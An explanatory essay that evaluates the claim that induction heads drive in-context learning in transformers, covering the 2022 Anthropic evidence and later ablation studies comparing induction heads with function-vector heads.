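Induction heads in two-layer models complete A B … A with B, the exact token that followed A earlier. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large language models contain a looser version, which completes A* B* … A with B when A* is similar to A and B* is similar to B. If A* and B* are French words and A and B are their English equivalents, such a head would help translate. They suggested that such heads might perform *most* in-context learning in large transformers. It is much easier to show that they perform some of it, and the team graded its evidence for the two claims separately.

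In 2022 nobody knew how to read such an algorithm from the weights of a large model with MLP layers, so the researchers had to make their case indirectly. They compared their approach to neuroscience, where people learn about a brain by watching it develop, studying injuries and recording from a few neurons. They tracked heads through training, changed the architecture to make induction easier, removed heads from small models and looked for heads that do more than copy.

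### Identifying a head by its behaviour

The team defined an induction head by two properties, which it must show on a sequence of random tokens that repeats:

- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens are random because a head might otherwise pass the test by attending to any earlier word that would plausibly come next.

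To score prefix matching, the researchers generated 25 random tokens, repeated them four times and averaged the share of attention that a head gave to the positions an induction head should attend to. To score copying, they calculated how much a head's output directly raises the logit of each token in a random sample, and what share of the increase goes to the attended token. They rescaled this share to run from −1, where the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, where it raises only the logit of the attended token. In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures based on the weights.

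A head can match prefixes without copying. In the full-scale models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes but had negative copying scores, so they didn't count as induction heads. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's core contributors, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that some heads attend as an induction head would but suppress the token they find. If "James Bond" has appeared before, such a head makes "Bond" less likely after "James". He could only guess why models learn to do this.

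A high score on random tokens also does not show what a head does with ordinary text. The essay *some common confusion about induction heads*, by someone who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, suggests that some heads do complicated things with natural text and fall back on induction when random tokens give them nothing else to use. A reply to the essay reports heads in GPT-2 small that depended heavily on distant context but scored low on induction. The behavioural definition may therefore include heads that mainly do something else and miss heads that matter for in-context learning.

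The essay's main criticism is that people treat the 2021 mechanism and the 2022 claim as being about the same thing. They explain the two-head circuit, then add that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, but the 2022 claim is about any head that passes the behavioural test.

### What 0.4 nats means

A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. The team measured in-context learning by comparing the average loss at two positions over 10,000 passages of 512 tokens:

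gain = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500.

The paper's formal score subtracts in the other order, so it is negative. Once a model has induction heads, the gain is roughly 0.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Since e⁰·⁴ ≈ 1.49, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, using the geometric mean over passages.

Very different patterns could produce this average. Every token's probability could rise by the same factor, for example from 10% to 15%. Or one token in ten could go from 1% to 55% while the others stay the same, which gives about the same average because 0.1 × ln 55 is about 0.4. Induction should produce a pattern closer to the second, since it helps a lot where text repeats and very little elsewhere.

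The choice of tokens 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary. By token 50 a reader would know the language and the type of document, and token 500 is near the end of the passage. The researchers tried other positions and reached the same conclusions.

### Thirty-four models

The evidence comes from 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models have one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. The team saved 200 snapshots of each. The six full-scale models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, but have only 14 or 15 snapshots each. The rest are small models trained on a different dataset, models with a modified attention layer, and controls for these.

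The researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, all on small models, because ablating heads in the full-scale models would have taken too much computation. A larger model has more heads to ablate, and each test takes longer, so the total computation grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 4/3. Testing a model with 1,000 times as many parameters would take about 10,000 times as much computation.

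### The phase change

The first argument is that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training. The gain from context was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Olsson and colleagues estimated that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms during this rise, a period they called the phase change.

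In the same period, some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly. The overall loss also fell faster for a while, leaving a visible bump in the training curve. The bump is notable because the curve averages over a huge variety of tokens, and gains in most abilities that interest people, such as arithmetic, would be too small to see on it. The team also recorded each snapshot's loss on 10,000 fixed tokens and reduced these lists to the two dimensions in which they varied most. In this space, the path of each model with more than one layer turned sharply during the phase change. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads in the standard architecture, showed none of these changes.

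An example from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* shows what the models learned. They became much better at predicting "leys" at the end of "The Dursleys", a name that appears several times, but *worse* at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A head that repeats what followed a word earlier in the text would explain this mistake, while a general improvement in language ability would not. The researchers offered this single passage only as an illustration.

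The timing is less precise for large models than it appears on the curves. The team saved snapshots of these models at intervals that double, so there is one at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later. At most one snapshot falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, compared with about fifty for the small models. Two changes that look simultaneous in a large model could therefore have happened quite far apart.

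The paper also gives two different ranges for when the phase change occurs. The main argument places it at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens and rules out a scheduled change in the training settings as the cause. The description of the small models places it at 1 to 3 billion tokens, a range that includes the end of the learning-rate warm-up at 1.5 billion. The warm-up is still an unlikely cause, because one-layer models did not go through a phase change.

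The 34 models also aren't independent tests. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have affected them at the same point in training. The researchers partly checked this by training small models on a dataset of internet books, and saw the same phase change. They trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the timing of the change depends on the random starting weights.

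The correlation could be real but have a different explanation. Models may learn at this point to combine the work of several layers, which produces induction heads along with many other changes, and those other changes might contribute much of the new in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues took this possibility seriously, and they could not rule it out from training curves alone.

### Smeared keys

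To go beyond correlation, the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. A standard induction head needs an earlier head to store the previous token at each position. In the modified models, each attention head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁.

The function σ turns any number α into a weight between 0 and 1, and training sets α separately for each head. In the sequence A B C A, if σ(α) is close to 0, the key at B's position is almost entirely the key for A. The head can then attend from the last A to B by matching the last A's query to that key, without using another layer.

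If induction is the main mechanism, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If it is one of several mechanisms, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues found that the modified one-layer model developed in-context learning, while an otherwise identical control did not. The modified two-layer model developed it earlier than its control. They present results only for these two sizes, although their argument refers to "two-layer and larger" models.

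This is probably the most informative experiment in the paper. As Nanda pointed out on the AXRP podcast, it doesn't depend on deciding which heads count as induction heads. It tests a prediction that follows from the mechanism and could easily have been wrong.

But smeared keys let a head select positions by the preceding token for any purpose, not just induction, so the result strictly shows that one-layer models lack this information. Nanda also noted that the change doesn't help with the alternative mechanism based on copied positions, or with matching longer prefixes. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. They thought the experiment gave little evidence about whether larger models also rely on other mechanisms.

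### Removing heads one at a time

The researchers considered ablation their strongest evidence. They ran a model once and saved every attention pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the saved patterns imposed on all the other heads. This procedure ignores a head's effect on where later heads attend. A previous-token head works mainly through that effect, so the method attributes the combined contribution of the previous-token head and the induction head to the induction head alone.

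In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The inference is unusually direct in these models because the only path to the logits that bypasses the heads depends on the current token alone. In-context learning therefore has to come from the heads, and removing a head essentially subtracts its contribution.

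The team also asked whether removing a head undoes the phase change. Let L be a model's list of losses on the 10,000 tokens. The researchers calculated the direction of change over the phase change,

v = (L_after − L_before) / ‖L_after − L_before‖,

and then, for each head, the dot product

(L_without head − L_with head) · v.

The result is negative if ablating a head raises the loss on the tokens that had improved. It was negative for induction heads, so removing them partly reversed the change.

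Ablating most *other* heads increased the measured in-context learning. This can happen even when the model gets worse, because the score is the difference between its loss early and late in the context. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, and removing a head raises these to 3.3 and 2.8. The model is worse at both positions, but its gain from context has risen from 0.4 to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of language and from repetition, so when removing a head damages the model's general knowledge, repetition has more left to contribute.

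The ablation results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can push an MLP neuron out of its normal range and damage the model even if the head had no important role. Ablation can also miss a head's importance, because an MLP layer might rely on two heads but work adequately with one, so removing either alone would have little effect. The team therefore considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads provide most of the in-context learning in these models.

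Two results don't fit the pattern, and the researchers listed both as unexplained. In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from ablating the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head developed late in training, and ablating it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change.

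### Heads that translate and match patterns

People use long prompts for much more than copying repeated text. If induction heads do most in-context learning in large models, at least some of them should do something more abstract than copying. The team looked for such heads in its 13-billion-parameter model and described three, all of which pass the test on random tokens.

| Behaviour | Layer (of 40) | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
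|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats text word for word | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translates | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches patterns | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

(The paper gives both layer numbers for the last head.)

The researchers gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model read one version, the translation head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the word due next, skipping back and forth where the word order differed. Nanda said on AXRP that he had found a couple of similar heads in GPT-J, an openly available model.

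To test pattern matching, the team wrote lines that each contained two words and a number. The number was 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. Just before the model had to produce a number, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same category as the current line. If the head had spread its attention evenly, about 25% would have gone there. It often ignored lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to a different category.

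The translation head's copying score of 0.20 is lower than the others', but well above the score of nearly −1 that a head would get if it raised all 25 tokens equally. Still, the head is far from a reliable copier. Even when it attended to the right foreign word, it did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process its output further. If so, the translation depends on other components as well as this head.

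It's also unclear why the same head both copies random tokens and translates. Copying may be a special case of a general rule, just as "translating" English into English is copying. Alternatively, the head may always match whatever representations it receives. This would produce a translation when earlier layers represent an English word and its French equivalent similarly, and a copy when those layers have done nothing useful. The team could not test these explanations because it could not trace the circuits.

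The examples show that a head can pass the random-token test and also behave in more sophisticated ways. They are weak evidence of how common such heads are, because the researchers chose these three from the model's 1,600 attention heads for being interesting. The researchers also did not ablate the heads, so this work does not show how much the model's translations depended on the translation head.

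### From the known mechanism to large models

The fifth argument starts from the circuit in the two-layer models. A head that searches the context for similar cases and copies what came next implements a nearest-neighbour algorithm, and such algorithms improve with more examples. Longer contexts supply more examples, so induction heads ought to make later tokens easier to predict. This is a convincing argument that induction heads contribute something in any model that has them, but it doesn't establish how much.

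For the two-layer attention-only model, the researchers argued by elimination that induction heads drive in-context learning. The only other plausible source was simple copying heads, but one-layer models also have those and gain much less from context.

Two outside researchers repeated parts of the work, and their comments appeared alongside the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that two-layer models reliably formed both previous-token heads and induction heads. When his group replaced a previous-token head's attention with a perfect version of its pattern, the model recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating the head. For an induction head, a simple rule that attends to exact matches recovered about 65%, and matching two tokens instead of one added another 10%. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found heads that meet the behavioural definition of an induction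 head in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. These replications support the existence of the heads and the basic mechanism, but neither tested the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

The sixth argument extends the earlier ones to large models by continuity. Every model with more than one layer went through a phase change, formed induction heads and ended with about the same gain from context. Olsson and colleagues questioned how the mechanism could change as models grow without affecting any of these measurements.

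The paper's appendix shows that induction heads form at different depths in small and large models. In the small attention-only models, they form in the last layer, where their output goes straight into the prediction. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most of them form before the halfway point, so many later layers can transform their output. This makes the comparison between small and large models less direct, though it doesn't show that the heads' role changes.

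Large models also have many more heads, and so more ways to combine them. If all of these combinations form during the phase change, those unrelated to induction might together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues called this the most compelling alternative. Nanda later told the AXRP podcast that the sixth argument was "kind of cheating". He thought its conclusion was correct, but that an extrapolation from the other five arguments should not count as a separate one.

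Some research by other groups also seemed to conflict with the hypothesis. Olsson and colleagues cited experiments by O'Connor and Andreas, who found that word order in the context matters, as induction would require. But O'Connor and Andreas also found that deleting everything except the nouns sometimes improved predictions slightly, even though it should disrupt most of the sequences that an induction head could continue. Olsson and colleagues replied that the improvement appeared only in models retrained on the altered text, where small differences between training runs could explain it.

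### How the team graded its evidence

Every argument comes with a rating, which is unusual for a machine learning paper. The first six rows below give the ratings for the claim that induction heads account for the *majority* of in-context learning. The last two rows give the overall ratings for this claim and for the weaker one.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
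| Phase change | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Abstract behaviours | None | None | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Continuity with small models | None | None | Analogy |
| **Overall: majority** | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |
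| **Overall: some** | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |

Each type of model gets the same overall rating as its strongest argument. For the majority claim in large models, that argument is the phase change, the only one the team rated "medium". The paper's best-known claim therefore depends mainly on a correlation in six models, each with about fifteen snapshots. "Medium" seems a little generous for that, although the smeared-key result in small models makes a causal connection more believable.

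The six arguments also give weaker support than their number suggests if they can all fail for the same reason. Nanda advised asking how correlated the lines of evidence are and which assumptions they share. Several of the arguments assume that the behavioural definition identifies the right heads. The phase change, the ablations and the continuity argument also use the same measure of in-context learning, so a problem with that measure affects all three.

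### A score that barely changes with size

After the phase change, the measured gain from context is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, and it hardly changes with further training. The similarity between the two models is puzzling because most people would expect a large model to make much better use of its context than a tiny one.

Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Nanda told AXRP that the 13-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 13-million-parameter one by roughly 1 nat at token 10 and 1.2 nats at token 100, and that its lead was about the same at token 8,000. The score compares tokens 50 and 500, so it leaves out most of the difference between the two models.

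Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models with equal gains may not be equally good at in-context learning. The large model starts from a lower loss at token 50 and has already made the easy improvements, so its 0.4 nats may be harder to achieve and may come from additional mechanisms. They could not explain why the greater ability and the greater difficulty would cancel out so exactly. They considered their case stronger for the end of the phase change than for the end of training, because a model could develop new mechanisms without any visible change in its score.

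Nanda was still puzzled a year later. He thought that heads like the translation head must help reduce the loss, but one of his guesses was that many of the things models do are too specialized to affect the average much. If few-shot learning is one of them, it would barely affect the score, and induction heads could account for most of the 0.4 nats without explaining most of what people mean by in-context learning.

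## Later tests of the induction-head claim

Later experiments suggest that few-shot learning and the improvement in predictions from longer context depend partly on different attention heads. The 2022 thesis is therefore better judged one claim at a time. It makes at least five claims: that most language models have induction heads, that these heads cause copying, that they cause few-shot learning, that they cause predictions to improve as the context grows, and that their formation explains the phase change. The evidence for the first two has grown since 2022, while the claim about few-shot learning now looks too broad.

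### Induction heads in more models

Anyone with access to a model's attention patterns can look for induction heads by running the model on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) scored every head in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Induction scores were similar at every size. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) tested eight small open models. The best head in each put between 87% and 98% of its attention where an induction head should, compared with about 1% for a random head.

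The largest model in these tests is OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found a small set of heads in its upper layers that score highly for both prefix matching and copying. In the largest models that Olsson and colleagues studied, most induction heads were in the lower half, so the depth of induction heads seems to vary between model families.

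The claim that induction heads are widespread is therefore secure, at least for heads that meet the behavioural definition.

### Copying

Researchers test whether induction heads cause copying by removing them and measuring how well the model still continues a repeated sequence. The result depends heavily on how many heads they remove.

Saldaña Ulloa set the output of the best induction head to zero, then did the same to 24 random heads, one at a time, as a control. The induction head's effect was 9.57 standard deviations above the average for random heads in OPT-125M, 4.25 in Pythia-160M, and 2.07 in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not significant.

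Removing the whole MLP block in the same layer lowered the copying score about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. This doesn't show that the MLP block finds the repeated token. Pythia-70M has 48 heads but only six MLP blocks, so removing a block takes out a much larger part of the model. Later layers also use the MLP's output for many purposes, and without it they receive inputs unlike any in training. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction heads contribute to copying, which the results support.

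This part of the preprint is a quick replication by a single author, who ran ten experiments on one consumer graphics card and withdrew the main conclusions of the last three. The test compares against 24 random heads, so its p-value cannot fall below 1/25, or 0.04, and the author did not correct for testing several models. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a stricter design for GPT-2 small, with 1,000 random draws of five heads and an unrelated arithmetic task as a second control. Its code also checks that each ablation removes exactly one head. This matters because each layer mixes its heads' outputs, and zeroing numbers after that step changes the predictions without removing any particular head.

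The weak effect in GPT-2 may mean that other heads take over. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), a preprint that covers several models, removing the top five induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from seeing a random sequence again. The effect was smallest in GPT-2 large (3.6%) and GPT-2 medium (4.7%), which the preprint attributes to compensation by other heads. But five heads make up 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small and only 0.7% in GPT-2 large. If larger models have more induction heads, removing five leaves more of them in place.

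Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by removing *all* the induction heads they could identify. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and sequences that are harder to continue than a plain repetition. For example, take three chunks made from the same tokens:

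- a b c
- b c a
- c b a

The model receives these chunks many times in random order. Within a chunk, c is followed by a in one case and by b in another, so a head that attends equally to everything that has followed c cannot predict the next token. A harder version also arranges the chunks into larger repeating groups.

All three models learned to predict both kinds of sequence. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drops.

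Some induction heads, mostly in later layers, also learned which earlier occurrence of a token to copy from. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text about visits to San Antonio and San Francisco that ended with a remark about seeing the Alamo, followed by the word "San". One of these later heads attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early induction head attended about equally to both. This extends what Olsson and colleagues had seen in their pattern-matching head, and suggests that the definition "finds the previous occurrence and copies what followed" is too narrow for some heads.

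The researchers traced part of this ability to heads that carry information about the preceding tokens. When they removed one such head, which attended to the previous token, an induction head in the next layer still found tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right chunk. Removing the previous-token head from the simple two-head circuit would stop the matching altogether, so other heads presumably supply the basic match. Saanum and colleagues call their account of the mechanism complete. That seems too strong, because the largest model could still make some correct predictions without its induction heads.

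Copying can also mean reproducing a word's meaning rather than its tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words even when a word spans several tokens. Token heads are vital for copying nonsense, while concept heads are responsible for tasks such as translating words. When the researchers removed the token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly, which is good evidence that token heads cause verbatim copying. Work in 2022 had left open why one head both translated and repeated random tokens. The 2025 results suggest that different heads mostly do these two jobs.

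### Few-shot learning and function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues described repeating an arbitrary sequence as a simple form of few-shot learning and saw this as a first hint of a broader connection.

Bansal and colleagues tested the connection in OPT-66B on 14 tasks, including question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. Removing 4,608 heads individually would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients:

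importance(h) = average of |A_h · ∂L/∂A_h|,

where A_h is the head's output and L is the loss on the correct answer. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the output shrank to zero. They then removed heads in order, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

Heads that matched prefixes well tended to be among the important ones. Most of the model's total prefix-matching score remained after the least important 20% of heads were removed, and it fell sharply only after 40% were removed. Bansal and colleagues took this as support for the 2022 thesis. But they did not test removing only the induction heads, so those heads could be important because of another property they tend to have.

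Crosbie and Shutova (2024) provided more direct evidence in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. According to Yin and Steinhardt, ablating induction heads in that study significantly reduced few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same effect in their own first experiments but suspected that function-vector heads were responsible.

To complete the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, big →" with "small", a model has to work out that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads, called function-vector heads, carry a compact representation of the task. Researchers can extract this representation, the function vector, and add it to the model's activations on another prompt. The model then performs the task even if that prompt contains no useful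 examples.

Yin and Steinhardt scored heads for this role in three steps:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in those prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer y:

score(h) = P(y | shuffled prompt, averaged output for h) − P(y | shuffled prompt).

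Function-vector heads can look a lot like induction heads. In GPT-J, an openly available model, Todd and colleagues found that the heads with the largest effect attended to the answers in the examples. Only some of these heads also passed the induction test on random tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. However, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Removing more of the top induction heads therefore soon removes function-vector heads too.

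To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while keeping any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other. They replaced each removed head's output with its average across tasks instead of setting it to zero. Each prompt contained ten examples. They scored heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so that they did not judge heads on the same tasks used to pick them.

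Without a control for overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, as in the earlier work. With the control, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either group had a similar effect.

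This is strong evidence against the view that induction heads alone drive few-shot learning in these larger models. But the comparison favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot prompts, and chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. Using different tasks for the final measurement prevents direct leakage, but heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers are still likely to matter more for other few-shot answers. The control also leaves any head in the top 2% for both scores in place in both experiments, so neither measures what such heads contribute.

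Accuracy scores can also miss an effect. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a preprint on models with about a billion parameters, studied a task that requires a number greater than one in the prompt. In OLMo 1B, removing five heads chosen for this task changed accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, but the correct answers' lead in logits fell by 1.98. In Pythia 1B, removing a similar set cut accuracy by 68.6 points, while removing the induction circuit changed it by less than one point. The OLMo result suggests that removing induction heads could weaken a model's few-shot answers without making many of them wrong.

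Induction heads may play a role in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Heads that ended up as induction heads never had high function-vector scores. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did.

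Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models may need induction heads as a stepping stone, even if they later rely on more sophisticated mechanisms. They also consider that some heads may keep doing both jobs, with their induction scores falling only because their attention becomes more varied. The main problem with this second explanation is that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also damages few-shot learning. Suppressing induction heads throughout training could test the stepping-stone idea by showing whether function-vector heads still form, but Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

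Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison on three new models, each 36 layers deep. One was a standard model with 3 billion parameters. Another started with four layers and grew four at a time by copying existing layers. The last ran one block of eight layers twice, so it had fewer distinct weights. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In each, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

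However, the models relied on induction heads to different extents. When the researchers removed many induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. The role of induction heads thus depends on how developers build a model as well as on its size. Because Kapl and colleagues used the same method of ranking and excluding heads as Yin and Steinhardt, their preprint extends the result to new models but doesn't address the objections to the method.

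### The gain along the context

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the 2022 paper's version of in-context learning, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, on 10,000 texts. This time, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the two effects were closer in larger models. Kapl and colleagues found the same ordering in all three of their models.

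| | Induction heads | Function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers find them | Attention on repeated random tokens | Effect on answers to few-shot prompts |
| Usual position | Early to middle layers | Slightly deeper |
| Appearance in Pythia training | Around step 1,000 | Around step 16,000 |
| Measure on which removing them does more damage | Gain along the context | Few-shot accuracy |

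The two measures can disagree because the gain is a difference between two losses. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a gain of 0.4. If removing function-vector heads raises both losses by 0.4, the gain doesn't change. If removing induction heads raises them by 0.05 and 0.25, the gain falls to 0.2, even though the model predicts token 500 better than it does without function-vector heads.

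Kapl and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they removed 9% of the heads and measured the damage at each position. The damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off soon after the first few tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. Function-vector heads still mattered more for predicting late tokens in the standard model, but induction heads eventually mattered more in the grown and looped models.

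Much of the dispute comes from the two meanings of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the biggest reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones, ahead of model size and the overlap between heads. Their results conflict little with the 2022 thesis if it is read as a claim about predictions improving later in the context. But the disagreement is also about substance, since Olsson and colleagues did suggest a link to few-shot learning, and Bansal and colleagues tested for one directly.

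Even for the gain along the context, the newer results support a weaker claim than the original. They show that induction heads contribute more than one other group of heads, but not that they account for *most* of the gain. In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either group made little more difference than removing random heads. This seems to conflict with the 2022 ablations, which were most convincing in small models. Part of the explanation may be that those models had no MLP layers. Yin and Steinhardt also left in place induction heads with high function-vector scores, which researchers had no reason to do in 2022.

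### Predicting when the heads form

Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change at about the same point in models of very different sizes. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, offer an explanation. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, and varied the batch size B (the number of passages per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per passage). They took the start of the sharp rise in prefix matching as the moment when the heads form. The number of updates needed was approximately

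U = e¹³·²⁶ / (B⁰·³⁷ C⁰·⁶²).

Each update covers B × C tokens, so the number of tokens needed is

N = UBC = e¹³·²⁶ B⁰·⁶³ C⁰·³⁸.

Model size was not a significant predictor, so the formula leaves it out. It gives these approximate values:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates before heads form | Tokens before heads form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2,170 | 71 million |
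| 16 | 2,048 | 1,820 | 60 million |

Larger batches and contexts make the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. If Olsson and colleagues used the same batch and context sizes for all their models, the formula predicts that the models would form induction heads at the same point. The shared timing would then come from the training set-up, and an odd stretch of training text would be a less likely cause. The agreement between models would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because anything else that depends on the same settings could appear at the same time.

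Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and the results were stable when the researchers repeated six configurations with three random seeds. But the correlation makes the formula look better than it is. Both counts are a number of updates multiplied by the same B × C, which varies so much between runs that the counts would correlate fairly well even if the formula predicted the number of updates poorly. The researchers also overstate their range of model sizes, describing 50 million to 7 billion parameters as more than three orders of magnitude when it is a factor of 140. The models above 350 million parameters were existing Pythia models.

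The Pythia models also provide a rough check. The research group EleutherAI trained them on batches of 1,024 passages with 2,048 tokens each, for which the formula gives about 390 updates. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads at around 1,000. The two figures are compatible, because Yin and Steinhardt looked at only eight points in training, and Aoyama and colleagues date the heads from the start of the rise. However, the formula is better at predicting the order of magnitude than the exact step.

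A longer context makes the right earlier token harder to find, but in ordinary text it also supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. In the experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, these benefits seem to outweigh the extra difficulty. This may explain why the effect of context size appears to conflict with the proof by Muşat and colleagues, in which the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic task.

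Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, probably because such short passages contain too little repetition. To study the effect of repetition, the researchers trained 60 models on artificial text and controlled two properties. *Frequency* is how often a token A appears again after it has appeared followed by a token B. *Reliability* is how often B follows A when A reappears.

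Reliability mattered more than frequency. Heads formed even when A recurred at only 10% of positions, as long as B followed at least 30% of the time, but they never formed when B followed only 10% of the time, however often A recurred. This makes sense because copying B helps only if B is a good prediction. In further experiments, even with high frequency and reliability, no head reached a high prefix-matching score when each token was statistically independent of the one before it.

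Other researchers have used tasks simpler than language to study what induction heads need to form. Aoyama and colleagues cite 2024 work by Singh and colleagues as a reason to expect that vocabulary size also affects when they form. They also describe experiments by Edelman and colleagues on random sequences of two to eight symbols. The models first treated all symbols as equally likely, then used how often each had appeared, and finally formed induction heads, which let them use which symbol tended to follow which.

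These experiments make the timing of induction heads much more predictable than it was in 2022, but they provide less evidence about whether the heads cause the phase change in language models. Aoyama and colleagues use "phase change" to mean the formation of the heads, so they predict when this happens but don't test how much of the accompanying improvement in loss comes from the heads. The smeared-key experiment of 2022 is still better evidence on that question.

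### Larger models

None of these experiments included a frontier model, and the comparisons that separate induction heads from function-vector heads stop at 7 billion parameters. The evidence from the larger OPT-66B is about overlap. The trend up to 7 billion parameters is also uneven, because Llama 2, one of the largest models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, had unusually low function-vector scores.

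Computation is less of an obstacle than it was for Olsson and colleagues. After identifying a group of heads, researchers can remove them all together and run the evaluation once. Identifying function-vector heads takes more work because researchers must replace each head's output separately. Outsiders can do this only for models whose weights are available.

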